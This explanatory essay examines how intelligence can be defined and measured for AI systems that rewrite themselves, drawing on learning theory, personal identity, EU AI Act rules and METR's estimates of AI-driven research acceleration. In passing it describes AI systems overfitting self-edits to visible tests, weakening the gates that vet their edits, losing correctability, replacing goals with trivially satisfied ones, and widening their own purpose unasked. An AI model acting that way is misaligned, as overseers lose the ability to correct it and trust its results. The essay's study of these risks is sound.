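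For humans, birth is a convenient point from which to start counting experience, and what evolution supplied is innate. For a system that rewrites itself, every rewrite is a possible starting point. Even the first version may contain a language model already trained on vast amounts of text, so counting from there leaves out most of the experience behind the system's performance.

Wang's measure avoids this accounting because it uses only the current rate. In the example, the first version gained 60 points in 90 hours, or about 0.7 an hour, and the rewritten one gained 20 in 10 hours, or 2 an hour. Calculating the second figure doesn't require knowing where the lessons came from. But for the same reason, the measure cannot distinguish a better learner from one that was given good notes.

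Testers could reduce the problem by stating which version they start from and using tasks that are new to every version of the system. Chollet already worries about what a system's developers know about the tasks. When a system rewrites itself, its earlier versions are among its developers, so a task that shaped their rewrites is no longer new.

### Improvements that damage learning

Neither definition specifies which rewrites preserve the ability to learn. Charles Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this question mathematically in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They divide a learner into five parts that it could edit.

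| Part | Example of an edit | Effect on what it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Changing the learning rate | Changes how it searches among rules, but not which rules are available |
| Representation | Adding new features | Can add rules |
| Architecture | Adding layers or a planner | Matters through the rules it makes available |
| Substrate | Moving to another kind of computer | Matters if memory becomes too small or new rules become available |
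| Metacognition | Changing how it approves edits | Determines which other edits it makes |

A "rule" here is a way of predicting an answer from an input. Let *R*(*h*) be the chance that rule *h* is wrong on a new example. A family *H* of rules is learnable if, for any margin ε and any risk δ of an unlucky sample, some number of examples is enough to find a rule ĥ that satisfies

$$R(\hat h) \le \inf_{h \in H} R(h) + \varepsilon$$

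with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the source of the data. In other words, the learner gets within ε of the best rule in the family. Theorists call this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

Whether it is possible depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of capacity. This is the largest number of examples that rules in the family can label in every possible yes-or-no combination. If a learner classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree *d*, the VC dimension is *d* + 1. For example, a polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so polynomials of this kind can produce every labelling of two points but not of three.

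A learner that edits itself can move from one family to another. The main theorem of Wang, Dorchen and Jin is that learnability survives exactly when there is a finite number *K* such that

$$\mathrm{VC}\Bigl(\bigcup_{H' \text{ reachable}} H'\Bigr) \le K,$$

where the union contains every rule in every family that the learner's way of choosing edits could lead it to. Limiting each family separately is not enough. A family with one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but a system that could move to any of infinitely many such families might have unlimited capacity overall.

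The theorem matters because an edit can improve results today while using up this margin. Suppose the polynomial learner has ten examples, some with wrong labels. Each increase in degree can improve the fit, and a polynomial of degree 9 can match all ten labels, including the wrong ones, but its predictions for other points may be poor. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call this conflict the "utility-learning tension". Utility is whatever measure the system uses to decide on edits, and the system accepts an edit once it has proved that the edit will immediately raise utility.

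Their proof that such a system can destroy its own learnability relies on the strong assumption that utility includes a bonus for capacity. They also assume that the system can always add capacity without fitting its present evidence any worse. Every such edit then raises utility, so the system keeps accepting them and its capacity grows without limit. In the polynomial example, a system whose utility depended only on fit would stop at degree 9 until it got new data, because a polynomial of that degree already fits all ten labels and a higher degree cannot improve the fit.

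"Unlearnable" means that no number of examples is enough for every possible source of data, though the system may still learn something. A program with a fixed amount of memory has finite capacity, so for real machines it is more useful to compare capacity with the amount of data. As a rough guide, the possible excess error is about √(*K*/*m*) for capacity *K* and *m* examples. With 10,000 examples, this is 0.1 for a capacity of 100 and 0.5 for a capacity of 2,500. A figure of 0.5 is of little use, because guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. These are worst-case figures, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that deep learning often does far better than such bounds predict.

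They propose two gates for edits. An edit passes the first only if it lowers the error on a separate validation set by at least 2*e* + τ, where *e* is the uncertainty in the measured error and τ is a chosen margin. If *e* is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, an edit that lowers the measured error from 0.30 to 0.22 just passes. The second gate keeps every new family inside a larger one, fixed in advance, whose capacity suits the amount of data. With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ, so a system that starts with a true error of 0.30 and could at best reach 0.10 would accept at most ten edits.

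The guarantee depends on the gates staying in place. If the system can edit them, it may have a reason to weaken them, and the paper does not claim to have solved this problem. Its theorems also assume independent examples from an unchanging source, which a coding agent at work would rarely have. Even so, the paper describes an agent overfitting its edits to a visible set of tests, and this seems to happen in experiments too. Such overfitting may explain why the two Gödel machines in the ELITE comparison improved so little on benchmarks that had not guided their rewrites, although those benchmarks did not measure whether the machines had also become worse at learning.

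### Staying open to correction

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the idea to learning from people. They call a self-modifying system "teachable" if it can still absorb new human information, including corrections and changed goals, after any sequence of edits that its controls permit. A system could lose this ability without aiming to resist correction, and while doing its job as well as ever. It might drop concepts that it needs to understand a correction, give corrections less and less weight when it updates, or adopt an approval rule that rejects edits that would make it easier to correct.

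Their experiment is small and does not involve a system that rewrites itself. They trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and another well past it. Accuracy was nearly identical, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. After both received the same correction, accuracy on related examples rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. The reported ranges around these figures overlap almost completely, so the result illustrates the idea but gives little evidence for it.

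The tests they propose are more useful for a definition. Testers could give a system a fixed number of corrections after each rewrite and check whether it applies them to new cases. This would measure one kind of learning directly, and testers wouldn't have to decide how much the system already knew.

### Learning without a settled goal

The universal intelligence measure gives two programs the same score if they behave identically, even if one worked out a new rule itself and the other was given the rule by its programmers. Chollet would count the second program's prior knowledge against it, and Wang would say that only the first had adapted. A definition based on learning can also count a rewrite that makes future learning easier without changing current performance. A goal-based score would include that benefit only if it later affected success at the chosen goals.

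Learning-based definitions also handle changing goals better, at least in Wang's version. When NARS derives a new goal from an old one, it treats the two independently, and *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* says the new goal may eventually suppress the old one. This is ordinary behaviour for an adaptive system, so we can judge its intelligence without choosing between its original and later goals.

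Measuring learning, however, still requires a standard of success. *S*(*t*) requires a set of problems and a way to recognise solutions. In Chollet's model, the scoring function is part of the task, and he deliberately does not explain why a system should try to score well. The program that replaced its chess goal with one that was always satisfied might still be able to learn any game quickly, but it would score badly because it had stopped trying. Both measures also compare a learner at one time with the same learner later, which assumes that a program is still the same learner after a rewrite.

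## Is it the same system after the rewrite?

Suppose a company replaces a program that solves 40 of 100 test problems with one that solves 60. The company now has better software, but neither program has become more intelligent. If the first program had written the second and replaced itself with it, many people would say that one system had improved itself, even if the two programs shared no code.

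Whether a rewritten system is still the same system matters for any definition that produces a score, because a rise from 40 to 60 is a gain in intelligence only if the same system received both scores. Pei Wang's rate of improvement, for example, would be meaningless if the scores came from two unrelated systems.

Philosophers have long discussed a similar puzzle about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one at a time until none of the originals is left. Unlike the ship, a self-rewriting system might be able to alter the records and tests that people use to identify it.

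### What a rewrite has to leave alone

Perrier argues that every modification must leave something unmodified. Otherwise we could say that one thing had replaced another, but not that a particular thing had changed. Perrier calls the unmodified part the "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. In John von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself, for example, the supplement is the machine's description of itself, which it follows and copies but does not rewrite while building. Similarly, if a coding agent rewrites its planner but keeps its memory and tests, we can cite those as reasons for calling it the same agent. It is harder to justify calling a system the same if it can also edit whatever it uses to tell its own parts apart and to recognise itself.

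Perrier expresses this algebraically by representing a system's states as vectors and defining three operations on them. One rewrites the system, one labels its parts, and one uses the labels to build the system's description of itself. The key question is whether changing the order of the operations changes the result.

Suppose an agent has 100 lines of planning code and 50 lines of memory code, and each line is labelled with the component it belongs to. If a rewrite deletes 30 planning lines, labelling the code before or after the rewrite gives the same result. If a rewrite moves 20 lines from the memory to the planner, the order matters. Labelling before the move leaves the planner with 20 lines marked "memory", while labelling after it marks every line in the planner "planner".

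The central theorem is that if the order of rewriting and labelling matters, then the order of rewriting and self-description matters too, unless the effects cancel out. A system's new description of itself can therefore differ from its old description transformed by the rewrite. The theorem assumes that the self-description is built by adding and multiplying the labelling operation and other operations that can be done before or after the rewrite with the same result. Given this assumption, the proof uses little more than a version of the product rule from calculus.

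This result is sound but limited. A pre-move inventory of the agent's code would be wrong afterwards, but the agent could make a new one. The theorem does not show that the agents before and after the move are different systems.

Perrier makes a stronger claim about what the paper calls "class A" systems. In these, a rewrite disturbs every part that the system distinguishes in itself, and the system's self-description depends on those parts. Perrier concludes that such a system has no unconditional identity and counts as the same system only relative to someone's choice of what to treat as fixed.

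The algebra does not prove this in general. It shows that anything preserved by both rewriting and labelling must meet a further condition, but it does not rule out that something meets it. Suppose an agent has four modules, and each rewrite swaps the contents of the planner and the memory, and swaps the contents of the tester and the editor. No module keeps its contents, so if the agent describes itself only by labelling its modules, it belongs to class A. Yet code never moves between the planner–memory half and the tester–editor half. That division survives every rewrite, which is enough for unconditional identity under Perrier's definition.

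The argument that superintelligent systems belong to class A has another gap. Perrier reasons that a maximally adaptive system must be able to change every part of itself, but it need not change every part at once. A system that replaces one of its ten modules each week could be completely new after ten weeks, yet nine modules would stay in place during each rewrite. Perrier's point still holds that whatever secures a system's identity during one rewrite may itself change in the next.

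Perrier also compares class A systems to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") and to Derrida's idea that identity depends on distinctions that never finally settle. These comparisons are philosophical interpretation. In classical logic, the liar sentence cannot consistently be either true or false, but a class A system only has two descriptions that disagree, and one of them may be out of date. In Perrier's algebra, the paradox arises when the order of two operations makes no difference, while the theorem is about operations whose order matters, so the paper's link between the two is an analogy.

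Perrier places no current system in class A, but describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as coming close because it changes both its policies and the framework that selects them. But in the 2025 experiments, people fixed the benchmark and the selection rule, so the system was further from class A than this description suggests.

### Records, descent and degrees of continuity

One reply, which Perrier accepts for ordinary software, is that something outside the system can establish its identity. Developers could keep a log on a computer that the agent cannot write to, recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each version and of its predecessor. Even if the agent rewrote all its files, the log would still show that version 31 came from version 30. Perrier also excludes from class A any system whose labels have fixed meanings that it cannot change. If the agent could write to the log, it could pass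 off an unrelated program as version 31, but preventing that is a security problem that doesn't require a new theory of identity.

However, a log records only which program followed which. The company in the opening example could keep an accurate log of replacing one supplier's program with another's. Causal descent handles that case better, because a later program then counts as the same system only if the earlier one produced it. But this rule is too broad, since an invoicing program that a coding agent wrote for a customer would count as the agent's later self. A successor presumably also has to take over the agent's role, and perhaps its memory and access rights.

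Descent can also branch. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a parent in its archive and may produce several children from it. If two children were both the same system as the parent, they would have to be the same system as each other, but they are different programs.

Derek Parfit used a case like this in *Reasons and Persons*, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant the halves into two bodies. Both of the resulting people remember his life and have his character. They can't both be him, but Parfit thought the man had little reason to think this was as bad as death. He concluded that psychological connection and continuity matter in survival, rather than identity. They can hold to different degrees and between one person and several later ones.

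We can describe software in the same way. Suppose an agent replaces a random 5 per cent of its code every week. It keeps about 51 per cent of the original after 13 weeks and about 7 per cent after a year. Each version is closely connected to the next, although the last has little in common with the first. On Parfit's view, someone who knows all this has no further fact to discover about whether it is still the same agent.

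The percentage of a system that survives a rewrite depends on what we count. Parfit also imagines a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and signs a document giving it to the peasants, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists. A chess program that replaced its goal with one that was always satisfied might keep 99.9 per cent of its code, but it would not have survived by the young Russian's standard.

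Parfit's approach seems sufficient for most comparisons of intelligence. Researchers can report that version 1 solved 40 problems and version 52 solved 60, and how much code, memory and outside help connected the two. The universal intelligence measure instead adds up the reward for whatever sends actions through a particular channel, so a successor inherits the score by taking over the channel. That works for a single replacement, but if an agent makes two copies of itself and both stay active, someone has to decide which of them has the channel.

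### How the law decides

Even if continuity is a matter of degree, regulators have to decide whether a rewritten system counts as the same system, because a company needs to know whether last year's approval covers this week's software. Regulators also need a definition that still applies after a system has changed.

In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI system as one that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives". Under a literal reading of this definition, a system that replaced its designers' objectives with its own would stop being an AI system. The revised definition of November 2023 refers instead to "explicit or implicit objectives" and adds that systems differ in how much they adapt after deployment.

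Custis, Walker and colleagues examine both versions in a set of commentaries on legal definitions of AI. Christine Custis thinks the revision accounts for AI agents whose objectives people did not define. Margaret Mitchell considers the new wording worse overall because it uses machine-learning terms in confusing ways. Nathan Walker notes that a 2020 US law still uses the older phrase, and proposes changing it to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". That would cover a goal a system derived from its designers' instructions, but perhaps not one it adopted in place of them.

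The European Union's AI Act closely follows the OECD's revised wording. Under the definition in *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The definition's opening words are unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026, which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A system can therefore change its goals and remain an AI system, but the definition doesn't establish whether it is still the same system.

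The Act has a separate rule for that, which covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, the company or other body that puts the system on the market, must first show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. In the European Commission's online text of the Act, *Article 43* requires a new assessment after such a change, and *Recital 128* says the system "should be considered to be a new AI system". If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

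These rules are still changing. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July, including Article 43. The Commission's online edition still shows the earlier wording, which is used here. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the high-risk duties will now apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027.

Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applications. The agent rewrites its own scaffold every week, but its language model doesn't change. The rules would probably apply as follows.

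| Week | Change | Status of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | It reads applications faster but ranks them as before | Same system |
| 8 | It stores recruiters' corrections, within limits that the provider assessed in advance | Same system |
| 15 | It adds a tool for analysing applicants' videos, which the provider did not foresee | Probably a new system |
| 22 | It starts assessing current employees for promotion, although nobody asked it to | Unclear |

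The entry for week 8 depends on counting a scaffold rewrite as learning. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and rewriting a scaffold seems to fit that description. But the recital also gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) likewise lists agent scaffolding among the changes that can alter a system's risks.

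A provider can't list in advance every rewrite an agent will make. It could instead set limits, such as which files the agent may edit and how far error rates may differ between groups of applicants. Schnurr reads the exception for learning systems as covering changes that stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It is less clear whether authorities would count a change as "pre-determined" if the provider had set only limits. The Commission was still preparing guidance in June 2026.

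Week 22 is difficult because the intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. An agent that changes the goal in its code does not change the meaning of those documents, so its new goal would not by itself be a new intended purpose. The rewrite might still be substantial if it affected compliance. Schnurr identifies a similar gap for general-purpose systems that drift into high-risk uses, because the relevant rule is better suited to people's deliberate decisions than to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour.

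Small changes can also add up. If each weekly rewrite lowers the agent's accuracy for one group of applicants by 0.2 percentage points, each drop looks unimportant, but accuracy falls by 10.4 points in a year. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but he also recommends keeping routine updates outside the rule. The series his paper appears in received support from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in that recommendation. The case for a cumulative check is still strong, because comparing each version only with the one before would miss the entire decline.

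The EU treats general-purpose AI models differently from the systems built on them. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which summarises the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), further development by the original provider never creates a new model. Another company becomes the provider of a new model if it modifies the original using more than a third of the computing power used to train it. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a modification using a further 1.2 × 10²⁴ could create a new model if another company made it, but not if the original provider did. Rewriting the scaffold around a frozen model involves no further training of the model, so by this test the model would stay the same through all 52 weeks.

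These rules determine who is responsible for a system and when its approval expires, but they would be a poor guide to whether it has become more intelligent. Under them, a planned rewrite that raised a system's test score from 40 to 60 might not make it a new system, while a change in its intended purpose could, even if its code and score stayed the same.

### Version, lineage or organisation

A definition of intelligence could apply to a single version, to a lineage of versions, or to a lineage together with the machines and people that keep it running. Suppose five weekly versions of an agent solve 40, 52, 48, 60 and 57 of 100 problems. Before the fourth week, the developers give the agent a newer language model. The first week's scaffold solves 50 problems when they later run it with that model.

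| Subject of the definition | Score after five weeks | Gain since the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 57 | None, since it did not exist then |
| Lineage | 57 (latest), 60 (best) or 51.4 (average) | 7 on the latest score, after allowing for the new model |
| Lineage with its machines and operators | The same three options | 17 on the latest score |

A single version is the easiest to test. Researchers can freeze it, copy it and repeat the test, and everyone knows which program earned the 57. But a frozen version never improves. At most, it produces a better successor, so under a definition restricted to versions, no system can make itself more intelligent. Such a definition is also awkward to apply to a system that updates itself after every task, because each version may exist for only a few seconds.

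The lineage fits what people usually mean by self-improvement, but it needs rules for which versions belong to it and how to combine their scores. Clade metaproductivity uses the best score, but someone who relies on the agent every day would care more about the latest version or the average. If two branches each solve 55 problems and 40 of those are the same, together they solve 70. It would be fair to credit the lineage with 70 only if the branches worked together and there was a way to tell which of their answers were right.

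Research on AI's effects commonly counts machines and operators as part of the system. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* contrasts technical definitions with ones that treat AI "from the outside", as a sociotechnical system that includes its developers and maintainers. Custis would also count the people who label data. According to Mondaq, the EU's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat several connected AI systems as one if their combined purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

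Schnurr's hospital example shows why this can make sense. One AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. When the risk system's provider recalibrates it, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Testing each system separately against its old specification could miss the change.

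An organisation is easier to identify over time than its software, because a company can remain the same company after every line of its code is replaced. But its score is hard to interpret because, as Koch argued, a wider boundary changes what we are studying. If the company hires better engineers who choose better rewrites, the score rises, but some of the intelligence it measures is human. An organisation's boundary depends on contracts and payrolls, whereas Orseau and Ring's agent can lose its boundary once it starts interacting with the world.

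The best choice depends on the purpose. The version is the best subject for a test of present ability, and the lineage for a claim about self-improvement, as long as researchers report outside help separately. The organisation matters most for responsibility and for predicting what a company will be able to do. Switching between them causes confusion. A developer who announces that an agent "improved itself from 40 to 57" has taken scores from two versions, credited both to a lineage and left out the people who supplied the new model.

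## Is a definition of intelligence needed at all?

A government deciding whether to restrict self-improving AI may only need to know how quickly the AI is getting better at writing software, doing science or finding security flaws, not how intelligent it is. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* recommends dropping the word in this way, as in the party game where players describe a word without saying it. Two people may disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, but they will probably agree on whether the air vibrates and whether anyone has the experience of hearing. People who disagree about intelligence can likewise discuss problem-solving, or whatever else each of them means by the word.

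Researchers dispute whether there is any single general capacity called intelligence. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) calls this dispute a "red herring" in discussions of the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's idea that machines could design ever better machines. The blog takes its reason from the philosopher David Chalmers.

### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first gives the argument for an explosion in terms of intelligence and then restates it without the word.

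1. Choose a capacity *G* such that systems with more of it can also create systems with more of it. Programming ability is his example.
2. Show that people can create a system with more *G* than they have themselves.
3. Choose a capacity *H* that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, and show that a large enough rise in *G* brings a rise in *H*.
4. Then, unless something stops these systems from using their capacities, *G* will rise far above the human level and *H* will rise with it.

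The first step needs a precise condition. Let *G*′ be the highest level of *G* that a system can give to something it creates. Chalmers requires that whenever system *a* has more *G* than system *b*,

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}.$$

If one system has 10 per cent more programming ability than another, it must be able to create something at least 10 per cent better than the other could. Chalmers calls the same claim about intelligence the proportionality thesis. Suppose people score 100 and can build a system that scores 110. That system can then build one that scores at least 121, and so on. The table compares this with a case where each gain is half the previous one.

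| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

In the first case, the systems pass 100 times the human level in the 49th generation. In the second, they never get more than about 21 per cent above it, even though every generation improves on the last.

The third step requires only that a high enough *G* brings any given level of *H*, not that *H* rises in proportion to *G*. It may even be enough for *G* to bring a greater ability to create systems with *H*. For example, better programmers might be better at creating happy systems, even though they are not obviously happier themselves.

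Chalmers notes that the process could start with a system well below the human level if that system could improve itself, and he gives the Gödel machine as a theoretical example. Experiments with coding agents have since tested a small version of the first step, and coding scores were poor predictors of the quality of later versions. A benchmark score may therefore be a bad choice of *G*, even if another measure of programming would work.

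The argument also depends on the scale. If we replace the scores 100, 110 and 121 with their logarithms, the first machine is 2.07 per cent above people, but the best machine it can build is only 2.03 per cent above the best machine people can build. The condition then fails, although the machines are the same. Chalmers accepts that some rescaled measure will almost always break the argument, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive judgements. He can drop the word "intelligence", but he still relies on a judgement about how much better one system is than another.

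### Can the growth last?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept, and concedes in a note that Chalmers's version might not need this assumption. He doubts the claims about how intelligence grows. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to explain what notion of intelligence makes it true, and why an increase in that kind of intelligence would proportionally improve the ability to design AI.

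His other main doubt is whether growth can continue through many rounds. Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. Research productivity in chip development fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept chips improving at the same pace only by spending far more. Early growth can also mislead forecasters. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

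Bottlenecks are a further problem. If a fraction *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Speeding up nine-tenths of the work without limit makes the whole only ten times faster.

Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thought a 10 per cent gain would more likely lead to a next gain of over 10 per cent. His evidence was that Alan Turing, with only a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have designed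 a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and the second applies to any choice of *G*. Turing's machines did not design anything, so the example doesn't show design ability passing from one generation to the next.

Chalmers's better reply is that growth need not last forever. A limited number of rounds of self-improvement could be enough, and a modest gain in ability combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. Thorstad disputes claims of growth by several orders of magnitude, so his paper does not rule out a shorter burst that would still matter to a government.

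Some of his evidence also depends on the scale used to measure progress. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But those ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear gain in rating therefore means an exponential gain in odds.

### Does intelligence depend on its situation?

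François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and repeated it in an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, *François Chollet*. He thinks that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment together, and said that believers in an explosion treat it as a property of a brain in isolation, like the height of a building. If only the brain improves, something else soon becomes the bottleneck. Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he had not met the right problem at the right time.

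Chollet's main example is science, which already improves itself because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers. He argues that science uses exponentially more resources while its output grows only linearly. As evidence, he cites work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of past discoveries. The ratings show no explosion in physics, biology or medicine.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but denies that it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, took three days to surpass what people had learned over centuries. Chollet had also argued that no system is generally intelligent, since no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world contains patterns, and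 that some methods can learn many more of them than others. For example, suppose one rule always gives a coin a 73 per cent chance of heads, and another starts with no assumption about the coin and updates after each toss. The second will soon do nearly as well on a coin with that bias, and much better on most others.

Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's reasoning would not show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, which also depend on their environment. He adds that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that a similar gap between people and an AI that did not share their goals would be a legitimate concern. If Chollet does not want to call that a gap in intelligence, Yudkowsky's reply is "call it what you like". This is Chalmers's strategy again, since objecting to the word does not remove the difference in what each side can do.

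The comparison with chimpanzees is a good reply to the claim that nothing can be much more capable than a person, but a weaker reply to the claim about bottlenecks. AlphaGo Zero could practise entirely on a computer because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas a program that designs drugs has to wait for trials. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that scientific progress has recently been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies and would not expect a single unified agent to have the same problem. Chollet accepts that something like an explosion is probably possible to some extent in a specific field. AI research is an obvious candidate because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments on computers.

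### What laboratories and evaluators measure

AI companies and the people who check their claims mostly follow progress in that one field, without first settling what intelligence is.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the main result, and the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a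 person supervises. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February and about 26 per cent in August, but did none of it with full autonomy.

A company could let AI lead a lot of work without making faster progress. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) therefore looked at the speed of progress. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae also reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and that this estimate is very uncertain too.

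The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other evidence about speed is weaker. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, and in a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. By the bottleneck formula, a 12-fold speed-up of 55 per cent of the work would only double the overall pace, so even accurate answers would be consistent with METR's estimate. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents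 had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

METR also measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd prefers this measure to other benchmarks because it concentrates on coding and AI research, the skills most likely to start a feedback loop. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though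 METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Thorstad challenged believers in an intelligence explosion to produce a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. Time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that AI models can complete, have grown exponentially for several years. But a model that can handle 16-hour tasks is not obviously twice as capable as one that can handle 8-hour tasks, so it is still unclear how time horizons translate into a scale of capability.

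### Evidence against a self-sustaining loop

In the self-sustaining loop that Chalmers described, better models would keep increasing the pace of research. A one-time doubling of the pace by AI tools does not meet that description, because an index that used to rise 1 point a month would then rise at a steady 2 points a month.

METR found that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI as an assistant. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, although the pace could increase further by default.

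The acceleration itself is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The index may exaggerate the gain because it uses tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 only slightly above the existing trend in time horizons at a 50 per cent success rate, and on or slightly below it at 80 per cent.

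On the other side, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, argues that someone looking only at public models could infer a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that unreleased models rule this out. It also says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that AI's help will keep growing, which is the point in dispute. The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1 to 26 per cent, which gives that assumption some support, but the figures come from Anthropic's own model rating the company's work.

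These measures already affect policy. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking the company has crossed it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The central estimate in its private report was just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. People could disagree about this without defining intelligence, and a better definition would not have settled it.

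### Do the measures smuggle in a definition?

Someone still has to decide which tasks go into these measures. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that such choices are never neutral. They regard intelligence, like health, as a "thick" concept, one that both describes behaviour and evaluates it. Even researchers who say they only want a common measure end up deciding what is valuable. The *Levels of AGI* paper, for example, leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. By the same reasoning, METR's time horizons favour work that people can specify in advance and check afterwards. A model that became much better at choosing which research questions to ask might hardly improve on this measure.

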